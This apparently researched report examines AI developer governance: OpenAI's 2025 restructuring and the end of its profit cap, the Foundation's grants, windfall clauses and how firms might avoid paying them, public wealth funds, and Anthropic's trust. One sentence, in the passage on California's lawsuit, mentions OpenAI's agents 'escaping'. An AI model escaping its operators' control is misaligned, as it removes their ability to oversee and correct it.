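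Not For Private Gain says the settlement conflicts with OpenAI's charitable mission but is still "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. Its comparison of the old structure, that plan and the settlement helps explain how critics who share many worries can disagree.

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
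| What power does the nonprofit have over the business? | It manages the business | A minority shareholder's powers | It appoints directors, can remove them and has a say over safety decisions |
| What can the attorneys general supervise? | The nonprofit's management of the business | Almost nothing in the business | How the Foundation uses its powers, and whether OpenAI keeps its specific commitments |
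| Does the nonprofit have a special right to govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |

The settlement is clearly better for the public than the plan was, but it compares less favourably with the old structure. The nonprofit lost its general authority over the business and its special right to govern AGI. It also can no longer cut Microsoft off on its own by declaring that OpenAI has achieved AGI, because an independent panel must now confirm any such declaration. Even if the panel confirms it, Microsoft keeps some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032.

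The old structure gave the nonprofit broad powers that it couldn't use without wrecking the company. The new powers are narrower but may be easier to use. Halting one model would upset investors and staff much less than dismissing the chief executive, so the committee is less likely to face a revolt. The attorneys general now also have specific commitments to check, whereas before they would have had to show that the nonprofit's directors had failed in their general duties.

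Some people who welcomed the settlement have since become more worried about OpenAI's conduct. Tyler Whitmer, who signed Not For Private Gain's statement, is one of the lawyers in a separate lawsuit that Public Citizen and other groups brought against several AI companies and the Foundation in November 2026 (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). This doesn't mean he was wrong in 2025, when Not For Private Gain said that how OpenAI used its new structure might matter more than the legal terms.

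Both views could be right, since a structure can be much better than the alternative and still go unused. The strongest evidence that the Foundation's control is real would be a record of the committee delaying a model, or demanding costly changes, against managers' wishes. It would also help to know whether the committee has its own staff, and whether the directors who sit on both boards have ever voted differently on one than on the other. Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to require the committee to record its decisions in writing as it makes them, which would let the attorneys general check whether it overrules managers.

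California's lawsuit may reveal some of this evidence. If it shows that the committee knew OpenAI's agents were escaping and ordered managers to fix the problem, the remaining question is whether they obeyed. If it shows that nobody told the committee, the Foundation has the same weakness its board had in 2023. If the committee knew and did nothing, Weissman's description would be hard to dispute, whatever powers the memorandum gives the committee.

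## What replaced OpenAI's cap on investors' profits?

The 2025 restructuring also changed who gets the money if OpenAI succeeds. Before then, OpenAI limited what each investor could earn and promised its nonprofit everything above those limits. Investors now own ordinary shares with no limit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and has a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold. This made the Foundation extremely rich on paper, but in exchange it gave up its claim to most of the profits if OpenAI becomes enormously successful.

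### How the cap worked

TechCrunch calculated in 2019 that an investor who put $10 million into OpenAI's first round that year could earn up to $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Altman once said that a company that built AGI might capture almost unlimited value, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

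The cap of 100 times applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps and that Microsoft was not part of the first round. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

When OpenAI announced the cap, it wrote that it might update the structure "as the world changes". In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would let the 100-fold cap rise. If the cap rose by 20% a year, for example, it would exceed 600 times the original investment after ten years. An investor whose returns grew more slowly than the cap might never reach it, and the nonprofit would then get nothing from that investor's stake.

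### What the Foundation got instead

Since October 2025, all of OpenAI's owners have held the same type of stock. The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion at the time. Employees, former employees and investors other than Microsoft had 47%.

The Foundation also received a *warrant*, a contract that lets its holder buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. OpenAI says that the Foundation will get "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040. The further the price is above that target, the more shares the Foundation gets. When Not For Private Gain assessed the deal in November 2025, OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the Foundation could get.

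According to Obsolete, The Information cited a person involved in the restructuring talks who said the warrant could give the Foundation shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a valuation of $5 trillion. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description. The company was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so the warrant would start to pay at roughly $5 trillion, and by OpenAI's account it should pay little at that point. Perhaps the Foundation can buy its shares at a price well below the target, but only the full terms would show whether it can.

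A tenfold rise in the share price also requires more than a tenfold rise in the company's value, because OpenAI keeps issuing shares. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). By November it had raised another $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. If all that money bought new shares, OpenAI now has about 18% more shares than at the restructuring. The company would then have to be worth about $5.9 trillion, not $5 trillion, for the share price to reach the target.

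At the end of 2025, the Foundation held shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to shares worth $26.8 billion. These figures come from its first tax filing since the restructuring, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are presumably the warrant. If so, the warrant was worth about a fifth as much as the shares, although any estimate of what it will be worth in 2040 is very uncertain.

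The Foundation's current stake is less certain. On the same assumption about new shares, the funding rounds of 2026 would have reduced it from 26% to about 22%. But in October La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the Foundation still held around a quarter of the company. At November's valuation, the stake would be worth between $275 billion and about $310 billion. That valuation could easily change. OpenAI had originally sought $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

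### When the cap would have paid more

A simple calculation shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Let V be the total value of OpenAI, and let C be the most that all the investors and employees with capped stakes could ever receive. Under the cap, the nonprofit would get V − C, or nothing if V is smaller than C. With ordinary shares, it gets 0.26V. The two are equal when

V − C = 0.26V, so V = C / 0.74

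OpenAI has never published C. If C were $500 billion, the two arrangements would be worth the same at a company value of about $676 billion.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's claim under the cap | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | Nothing | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $750 billion | $325 billion |
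| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.4 trillion | $8 trillion |

The last row uses a figure that Obsolete derived from the work of Anton Korinek, an economist who estimated that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. These numbers may be fanciful, but OpenAI designed the cap for success on roughly this scale. The shares are worth more to the public than the cap would have been in modest outcomes, but in extreme ones the cap would have been worth several times as much as the shares.

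The table doesn't include the warrant. Even if the warrant were worth $500 billion when OpenAI reached $5 trillion, which is a generous guess, the Foundation would have $1.8 trillion in total, $2.7 trillion less than under the cap.

The result depends heavily on C, which would have kept growing. If the investors who provided $122 billion in March 2026 had accepted a fivefold cap, C would have risen by $610 billion, and the company value at which the two arrangements are worth the same to the nonprofit would have moved from $676 billion to $1.5 trillion. At OpenAI's current valuation, the nonprofit's claim under the cap would then be worth $140 billion, about half the value of its shares. If every cap had instead risen by 20% a year for ten years, C would have grown from $500 billion to $3.1 trillion. At a company value of $5 trillion, the nonprofit would then get $1.9 trillion, compared with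 $1.3 trillion from a 26% stake.

So the public may well be better off with the shares if OpenAI's value stays near its current level. But this doesn't mean the nonprofit got a fair price in 2025, because a claim on the extreme outcomes was valuable even before anyone knew whether they would happen. If OpenAI had a 10% chance of becoming worth $5 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing, it would be worth $500 billion on average, which was its actual valuation at the restructuring. A 26% stake would then be worth $130 billion on average, while the nonprofit's claim under the cap would be worth 10% of $4.5 trillion, or $450 billion. If OpenAI were instead certain to be worth exactly $500 billion, the claim under the cap would be worth nothing.

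The example is deliberately extreme, and real investors don't think OpenAI will be worth either $5 trillion or nothing. But outsiders can't tell whether the exchange was fair, because they don't know the terms of each cap or how likely investors thought the best outcomes were.

Shares can give the nonprofit money sooner than the cap would have. A charity that owns shares can sell some of them long before the company makes a profit. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have had to wait until investors had received their maximum returns, and OpenAI is still losing money. Interfax-Ukraine reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, made a similar point when he said the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Getting money early matters if some of the most useful spending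 is on preparing for AGI.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better, which could bias its safety committee. The concern is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to the cap, under which the nonprofit would have earned almost nothing unless OpenAI became enormously profitable. The warrant also depends on the share price in 2040, so delaying one model by a few months would have little effect on its value.

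### Why OpenAI removed the cap

Altman wrote in May 2025 that the capped structure made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He described the change as a move to a simpler structure, not a sale. In September, Taylor added in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the change would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required.

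OpenAI did need capital. According to Obsolete, investors approved the restructuring in return for an end to the caps, and their approval spared OpenAI from repaying them $26.6 billion. SoftBank also approved another $22.5 billion of investment.

Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, had argued that a cap of 100 times the original investment doesn't really stop a company from raising money. His argument is convincing for the first investors but not for later ones. Someone who invested at a valuation of $500 billion with a fivefold cap would stop gaining once OpenAI was worth about $2.5 trillion, only twice its current valuation. Such an investor might reasonably prefer a rival that offered uncapped shares. A stock market listing would also have been awkward if each owner's shares had a different cap.

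Altman's argument about competition is weaker. If many companies share the profits from AGI, OpenAI is less likely to make the enormous returns that the cap was meant to limit, so keeping the cap should cost its investors little. Obsolete concludes that investors would have pushed to remove the cap only if they saw a real chance of reaching it. In that case, removing it transferred something valuable from the charity to the investors. The best defence of Altman's position is that capping one company among many puts it at a disadvantage while leaving most of the industry's profits untouched, but that is also a reason to cap all of the companies.

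Critics also dispute whether the nonprofit received enough in return. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI may be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history" because it voluntarily gave so much to private investors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit held most of the rights to the company's profits and was giving them up for a minority stake. According to Obsolete, he also thinks that control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to between 20% and 40% of the business, before counting any profits above the caps.

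His argument about control is less persuasive now that the terms are known, because the Foundation kept the right to choose the directors of the business. His argument about profits is stronger. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit had about 2% of the equity and the right to all profits above the caps, according to Not For Private Gain. It exchanged its right to those profits for another 24% of the equity and a warrant of unknown size, and nobody outside the negotiations can check the price.

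A larger warrant could have met more of the critics' concerns without capping each investor's profits. It would have cost investors nothing in the outcomes they considered normal, and given the public a bigger share of the gains in extreme ones. OpenAI says that the nonprofit's directors had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. But Altman was one of those directors, and nearly all of them would also run the business that needed the investors' money. The attorneys general could have objected on the public's behalf but chose not to.

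The cap therefore ended as the commitment problem predicts. OpenAI made the promise when investors seemed unlikely ever to reach the cap, and the parties agreed to end it once investors had a serious reason to care. But the nonprofit received shares worth $130 billion because it had a legal claim to give up.

### What the Foundation has paid out

The Foundation's shares in OpenAI help the public only if it turns them into something useful. When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but gave no timetable. In March 2026, OpenAI said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including early payments towards the $25 billion.

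The nonprofit had never given away this much money. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reports the nonprofit's spending in earlier years, and the tax filing and later news reports cover the period up to December 2026.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $51 million | All the nonprofit's expenses |
| 2019 | $3.3 million | All the nonprofit's expenses |
| 2024 | $7.6 million | Grants |
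| 2025 | About $41 million | Grants to more than 200 organisations |
| 2026, over about eight months | $1 billion approved, several hundred million dollars paid | Grants |

Most of OpenAI's staff moved with their work from the nonprofit to the new company in 2019, so the steep fall that year doesn't mean that OpenAI suddenly stopped giving money away. But for several years afterwards the nonprofit had very little money of its own. It received $4,433 in contributions in 2024 and began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Tax forms are a reasonable guide to how much money OpenAI has shared. They don't show whether its products serve humanity, which is why Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that they are a poor guide to whether OpenAI is fulfilling its mission.

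The figures for 2026 come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants by early December. That nearly fulfills its March promise, with more than three months left, if approving a grant counts as investing the money. Its actual payments are still some way short of the promised amount.

The largest grants the Foundation has disclosed are for health and the economy. In May it set aside $250 million to study how AI affects jobs and the economy. In August it gave $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, which helps people get treatment for hepatitis C, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) explain that a month later the Foundation announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that researchers can use freely. They argue that some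 valuable datasets would never exist without such funding, because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them.

Obsolete predicted in May 2025 that the nonprofit would spend most of its money on OpenAI's services for charities and governments that could cause problems for the company. The grants made public so far don't fit that prediction well. The fund that seems closest to it gave $50 million to 163 US nonprofits in October 2026 to explore uses of AI, but the OpenAI Foundation lets them use any company's tools or none. Such grants could still earn OpenAI goodwill, though they are a small part of the total.

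A billion dollars is a lot for an organisation that was still hiring its first senior staff in March, and giving money away too quickly can waste it. But a billion is also less than 1% of the $167 billion the Foundation had at the end of 2025. US law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on holdings of that size. The rule doesn't apply to the Foundation, because it isn't a private foundation under tax law.

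At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion it has pledged. The pledge was about 19% of the value of the Foundation's shares in October 2025, but is only 8% or 9% at November 2026 prices. OpenAI described the $25 billion as an initial commitment, so the Foundation may well promise more, but its board decides whether and when to do so.

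## Would a windfall clause bind a firm that had become extremely rich?

The Foundation's board decides how fast to spend its fortune, and it could keep postponing the spending. A windfall clause would leave a firm less choice, because the firm would sign a contract years in advance that fixed how much it had to give away and when. No AI developer is publicly known to have signed one, so predictions about whether a clause would work rest on legal argument and economic theory.

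### From a principle to a formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom ended his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a "common good principle". Cullen O'Keefe, who led GovAI's work on the windfall clause, summarises the principle as the premise that advanced AI should serve only the benefit of all humanity. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* traces the idea for the clause to the same book. GovAI turned the idea into draft terms in 2020, with some funding from OpenAI. GovAI wanted to start a discussion, and wrote that it wasn't very confident that firms should adopt the clause, all things considered.

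Under GovAI's draft, a firm signs a contract to pay a recipient, such as a charity or a trust, that will spend the money for the public. Each year the firm compares its pre-tax profit with world economic output. It owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, then 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%. GovAI offers these rates only as an illustration.

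Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend* puts 0.25% of world output at about $275 billion, so total output is about $110 trillion. A firm whose profit was 2% of that would make about $2.2 trillion.

| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Amount of profit | Rate | Firm owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $110 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $990 billion | 1% | $9.9 billion |
| 1% to 2% | $1.1 trillion | 20% | $220 billion |
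| Total | $2.2 trillion | 10.45% overall | $229.9 billion |

GovAI found no firm in history whose profits had reached 1% of world output. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of world output. OpenAI is still losing money, so it would owe nothing under a windfall clause today.

GovAI tied the trigger to world output because a profit that looks like a windfall now might be unremarkable in a much larger economy. The 1% band is meant to get a firm used to paying while the sums are small. Those payments would also make it harder for the firm to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

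The contract also needs a recipient with the money and the motive to sue. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a body designed for this role, which would hold the windfall for all of humanity and start by paying a basic income to the poorest. The Windfall Trust now works mainly with governments, and CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator". That focus is understandable while there is no windfall to hold, but a firm that wanted to sign might first have to help create a recipient that could sue it.

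### Why a firm might sign

The main attraction of a windfall clause is that a distant and unlikely payment costs very little today. GovAI imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it succeeded, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments were worth about $65 billion in 2019, so a 1% chance of owing them cost $649 million. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away about $414 million that year.

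In return, the firm would get some benefits immediately. It might find it easier to recruit researchers who care about the effects of their work, and governments might be less inclined to tax it heavily or seize its assets.

The same arithmetic shows why GovAI thought firms should sign soon. If the firm had a 10% chance of reaching those profits in ten years, the expected cost would be about $170 billion, some 260 times as much. Signing would have cost developers least when hardly anyone expected them to earn a windfall. Investors who value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion are already paying for a chance of enormous profits, and they would notice a promise to give away part of those profits.

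GovAI also worried that investors would prefer firms that hadn't signed the clause. It suggested paying the recipient in shares and letting the firm sell new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim on the windfall. That would help the firm raise money, but each of these shares it sold would leave less for the public.

### May directors sign away future profits?

Directors of an ordinary US company must act in the company's interests, so a shareholder might sue them for promising away billions. GovAI argues that such a lawsuit would probably fail in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts there rarely second-guess directors' decisions, and they accept that gifts to charity can earn a company goodwill. O'Keefe counted seven US cases in which shareholders challenged a company's charitable giving, and the company won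 each time.

Delaware also requires gifts to be reasonable. Its courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts as a guide, which GovAI gives as 10% of taxable income. The firm in the table would pay slightly more than that, and a firm that earned 10% of world output would pay about 18%.

GovAI argues that a court should judge the contract by its expected cost on the day the directors signed it. It compares the clause to stock options. In 2005, Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion. The whole company had been valued at only $100 million earlier that year. The grant was probably reasonable when nobody knew how much the shares would be worth, though it looks absurd in hindsight.

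Little case law supports this argument. GovAI found only one Delaware case about what size of gift is reasonable, in which the court approved a settlement over a company's donation to a museum, worth at most 17% of the company's net income. The argument also depends on a windfall being unlikely. GovAI accepts that directors might breach their duties by signing when windfall profits were imminent, so both the legal and the commercial case for signing weaken as a windfall becomes more likely. OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors may have more freedom to sign, because both firms are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider the public.

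Even if the directors were entitled to sign the clause, shareholders might later try to stop the payments. GovAI expects a court to refuse, because stopping them would hurt a recipient that had done nothing wrong. It cites a dispute over the sale of the energy company El Paso, in which a Delaware court thought the shareholders would probably win their claim but wouldn't rewrite the contract at the innocent buyer's expense.

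### How a firm could avoid paying

A valid contract may do little to restrain a firm that can break it cheaply. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a series that a law student set aside in 2023, examines the clause under English law and concludes that the recipient would have almost no useful remedy. The author isn't an experienced lawyer and no court has tested the argument, but the basic rules on damages are similar in other common-law countries.

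Suppose a firm is close to earning a windfall and sells its most important technology to a company that hasn't signed a windfall clause. The intended recipient of the windfall money sues for *damages*, which are meant to put it in the position it would have been in if the firm had kept its word. But the recipient has lost only the chance of a future payment, so the court has to estimate that chance. English courts award nothing for losses they consider "remote speculation".

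If the true chance of a single $230 billion payment were 20%, the loss would be worth $46 billion. A judge who put the chance at 1% would award $2.3 billion, and a judge who found the idea fanciful would award nothing. To win more, the recipient would have to prove that one company had been about to earn more than 1% of world output, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

The recipient could instead ask for *specific performance*, a court order to do what the contract says. English courts usually refuse to grant one if they think damages are adequate, and they may well think so when the promise is to pay money. They also refuse if the recipient gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would make the firm break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. A firm could therefore break its promise and block the most useful remedy at the same time by selling its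 technology to such a buyer.

A firm that wanted to escape the clause would do better to keep its profits from reaching the trigger than to reach it and refuse to pay, because anyone could then work out the debt from its accounts. It couldn't assign the profits to a subsidiary, since GovAI would count the profits of the whole group. Selling the AI business for cash wouldn't help either, because the price would count as profit. But the firm could exchange the business for shares in a company that hadn't signed the clause, then pass those shares to its own shareholders before outsiders realised what the business was worth.

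Spending can also keep profits low. Research and rented computing count as costs, and a firm may have honest reasons to spend heavily on both. Anthropic never signed a windfall clause, so its roughly $895 billion of purchases and leases can't be an attempt to avoid one. But a firm with bills that large could gain great influence over the economy long before it reported a windfall.

A firm might also break the contract openly because doing so was cheaper than keeping it, which lawyers call *efficient breach*. Suppose it owed $230 billion and could contest the debt for $1 billion in legal fees. It would pay $231 billion if it lost and $1 billion if it won. Contesting the debt would be cheaper on average unless the firm had more than a 99.6% chance of losing.

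This calculation leaves out interest on the debt, the firm's reputation and its leaders' consciences, any of which could change the result. But damages normally only compensate the recipient for its loss, so a firm that thinks it has even a small chance of winning has a financial reason to fight the claim. The parties can't remove that reason by agreeing on an enormous penalty, because English courts won't enforce penalties that are far out of proportion to the recipient's legitimate interest.

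An extremely rich firm might also use illegal tactics. GovAI mentions bribing or threatening judges, witnesses and lawmakers. It suggests choosing courts in a country with strong institutions, but O'Keefe said he didn't expect the project to solve the problem of companies that rise above the law.

### Delaware and English law

The country whose law governs the contract makes a difference, and a firm can choose this when it signs.

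| Issue | Delaware or general US law | English law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to act in good faith | Courts read one into every contract | Courts rarely do, and may interpret a written duty narrowly |
| Promise of a gift to charity | Often enforceable, though some states require that somebody acted on the promise | Enforceable only if the firm signs a formal deed or gets something in return |
| Directors' freedom to sign | Wide, but gifts must be reasonable | Very wide, unless no reasonable director could have thought it good for the company |
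| Creating a new class of shares for the recipient | May require a change to the corporate charter | Requires 75% of shareholders' votes, unless the company has other rules |
| Several rivals signing | Regulators have accepted that joint social projects can be harmless | A small risk that regulators would treat a publicised campaign as collusion and void the contracts |

A duty of good faith matters most, because nobody can foresee every trick a firm might use. If the duty is broad, a recipient could challenge a sale that was technically allowed but defeated the purpose of the contract. English law has no such broad duty, so *England & Wales & Windfalls* advises English developers to look for another country's law and everyone else to avoid choosing English law.

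### Repairing the contract

Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. The recipient could provide a small service in return for the promise, so that it isn't purely a gift. The contract could explain its purpose in detail and require the firm to give notice before transferring any important technology. With even a day's warning, the recipient could ask a court to block the transfer. The firm could also agree in advance to pay the recipient's lawyers and, as GovAI suggests, to share any AI system that would give the firm an advantage in court.

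The problem with damages is harder to fix. A panel of experts, rather than a judge, could estimate the chance of a windfall, but the firm would help choose the panel and could insist on people sceptical about AI. The contract could also state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic possibility. A court might refuse to apply that term if it led to a bill for billions of pounds that looked like a penalty.

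The most promising fix is to promise shares instead of money. The firm could give the recipient bonds that turn into shares when its profits reach the trigger, or a special class of shares from the start. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares when nobody can buy them elsewhere, because money is then a poor substitute. Shares that the recipient already owns are better still, because the firm can't withhold them, although it could try to reduce their value.

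The OpenAI Foundation's warrant is somewhat like a windfall clause based on shares. But if the company refused to honour it, the Foundation would have to decide whether to sue, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board. A better-drafted contract wouldn't help if the recipient were reluctant to enforce it.

### Would competing firms join, and would they stay?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) makes a more optimistic argument. It uses game theory to show that firms could gain from signing even if they had to give away their entire windfall, because the clause would make a race between them less dangerous.

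In the model, several firms compete to build transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much firms mind a rival winning. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

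When the firms know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second firm. A leader with a small lead takes more risks, and so does one that would hate to lose.

Under a windfall clause, the winner gives away a share τ of its prize. Let *d* be how bad the firms consider this donation, compared with a disaster. The clause reduces *e* to

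*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

because winning now brings less than before. It also multiplies every firm's payoff by 1 − τ*d*, to account for the donation.

For example, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. Without a clause, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If *d* is 0.4 and the winner must give away half its prize, *e* falls to about 0.31 and the safety level rises to 0.64. The leader's average payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.51, even after the donation, because disaster is less likely.

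Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to fear being the only one bound. In their main two-firm example, both firms gain from pledging the whole windfall as long as *d* is no higher than about 0.4. Firms are more willing to sign when they have more competitors or when losing matters more to them, because those races are more dangerous without a clause.

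They also conclude that firms would rarely want to leave once they learned who was ahead, so an early pledge is credible. The model's own payoffs support this less strongly. A leader ahead by at least *e* can be perfectly safe and still win, so it would prefer to have no clause, which costs it a donation and gives it nothing. In the main example, where each firm's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the leader is that far ahead about 56% of the time. A controller with a long lead, the firm the public would most need to bind, is in the same position.

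The model also assumes that the winner pays. Before the race ends, a firm has a reason to support the clause because it makes rivals less reckless. Once the firm has won safely, it has already received this benefit, much as Kydland and Prescott's government already has the invention when it considers cancelling the patent. The model therefore gives firms a good reason to sign, but payment would still depend on a court. Getting every serious competitor to sign, including those in other countries, would also be difficult.

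### Sharing money without sharing control

A firm could honour a windfall clause and still be the most powerful company in the world. After paying $230 billion, the firm in the example would have almost $2 trillion of that year's profit left before tax. It would also still decide what its AI systems did. GovAI acknowledges that the clause leaves control in private hands, and even its share-based versions would give the recipient no votes. GovAI also argues, correctly, that losing some profit would slightly reduce a firm's power.

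*Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing profits as a separate goal, and the methods it considers include taxes and the windfall clause. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues for starting earlier, by giving many people a real opportunity to benefit from AI as it develops. If that worked, there would be less concentrated wealth to redistribute and less need to trust an extremely rich firm to keep its promise. But it would require more from developers and governments now, whereas a firm can sign a windfall clause and carry on as before.

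### Public wealth funds

Several proposals from 2026 would give the public shares in AI companies without waiting for a windfall. GovAI considered a fund of this kind in 2020. It saw an advantage in that firms would get used to sharing from the start, and people could be given votes as well as dividends. But it expected firms to resist because the cost would be immediate, and it noted that a US government that took shares by force might have to pay for them.

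Valenti, who writes that the windfall clause "has mostly sat on the shelf", stays closer to the original but changes the rates. A firm would owe nothing on profit up to 0.25% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.25% and 0.5%, 10% on the part between 0.5% and 1%, and 25% on the rest. The firm in the example would owe about $333 billion, or 15% of its profit. Valenti would also add a small fee on the electricity that large AI data centres use, to raise some money before any firm earned a windfall.

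In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund", according to *Wind of change*. Morin (2026), citing the Financial Times, writes that Altman has since proposed giving the US government about 5% of OpenAI through a fund like Alaska's, which uses oil revenue to pay every resident each year. Under his proposal, other leading American developers would contribute similar stakes. OpenAI's 5% was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation and would be worth $62.5 billion at November's.

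Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* quotes the Financial Times as saying that the offer was meant to "secure good relations with the administration and address political blowback". GovAI had listed much the same motive among its reasons for a firm to sign a windfall clause. A selfish motive matters less when a firm hands over shares immediately, because the public doesn't have to rely on its goodwill later. The bigger problem is that a fund modelled on Alaska's would pay only Americans, although OpenAI promised to benefit all of humanity. GovAI preferred a contract to a national tax partly because a contract could direct money to the whole world.

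Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control. The US government acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but *Wind of change* describes the stake as passive, with no votes or board seats. Prospect reports that in June 2026 President Trump announced a meeting with AI executives about "giving back something to the public".

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have power as well as money. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, of 50% of the ownership of AI companies with more than $200 million in relevant receipts, according to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*. Half of OpenAI would be worth $625 billion at its November valuation. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports that he wants the public to have "the ability to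 stand up and say no" to harmful developments.

The American Action Forum objects that giving the government a say in company decisions would slow innovation and leave consumers with fewer new products. A government that owned half of every leading developer would also profit from the companies it was supposed to regulate. If its shares carried votes, it could control several powerful AI systems at once, and the public would then depend on the government's promises about how it would use them.

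## Can Anthropic's trust overrule its founders and investors?

A windfall clause or a public wealth fund would share a developer's money but leave its leaders in charge. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust shares control instead. Its trustees have no claim on the profits, but they elect a majority of the board, which gives them more formal power than outside investors have. The founders are harder to overrule. They received just over half of the general shareholder vote when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and they can apparently join with the employees to overrule the trust.

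### The design of 2023

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, included an early version of the trust. When Anthropic announced the finished design in 2023, it said it didn't expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary business decisions. It wanted them to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure the company's leaders had reason to check new models for catastrophic risks rather than race to release them.

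The trustees act through a special class of stock called Class T, which lets them elect and remove certain directors. They had the right to fill one of five board seats at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

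They can also ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need. Anthropic's outside lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, say the company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if fulfilling the request would clearly take unreasonable cost or effort.

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue careless trustees. Anthropic's trust agreement instead lets the company enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees may need to restrain these same people, who could argue in court that the trustees had neglected stockholders' financial interests, since the trust's purpose includes those as well as the public's. Anthropic's trustees have to weigh profit when they decide a safety question, which directors of OpenAI's business must ignore.

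### What the corporate charter revealed

Early critics complained that much of the agreement was private, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust had real power. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it hadn't disclosed how large the supermajority had to be. If the threshold was low, a few big investors might be able to abolish the trust. Amazon and Google had supplied most of the $7 billion Anthropic raised in the year to May 2024, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Critics also imagined an investor buying enough shares to reach the threshold, installing managers who cared more about profit, and selling the shares at a higher price.

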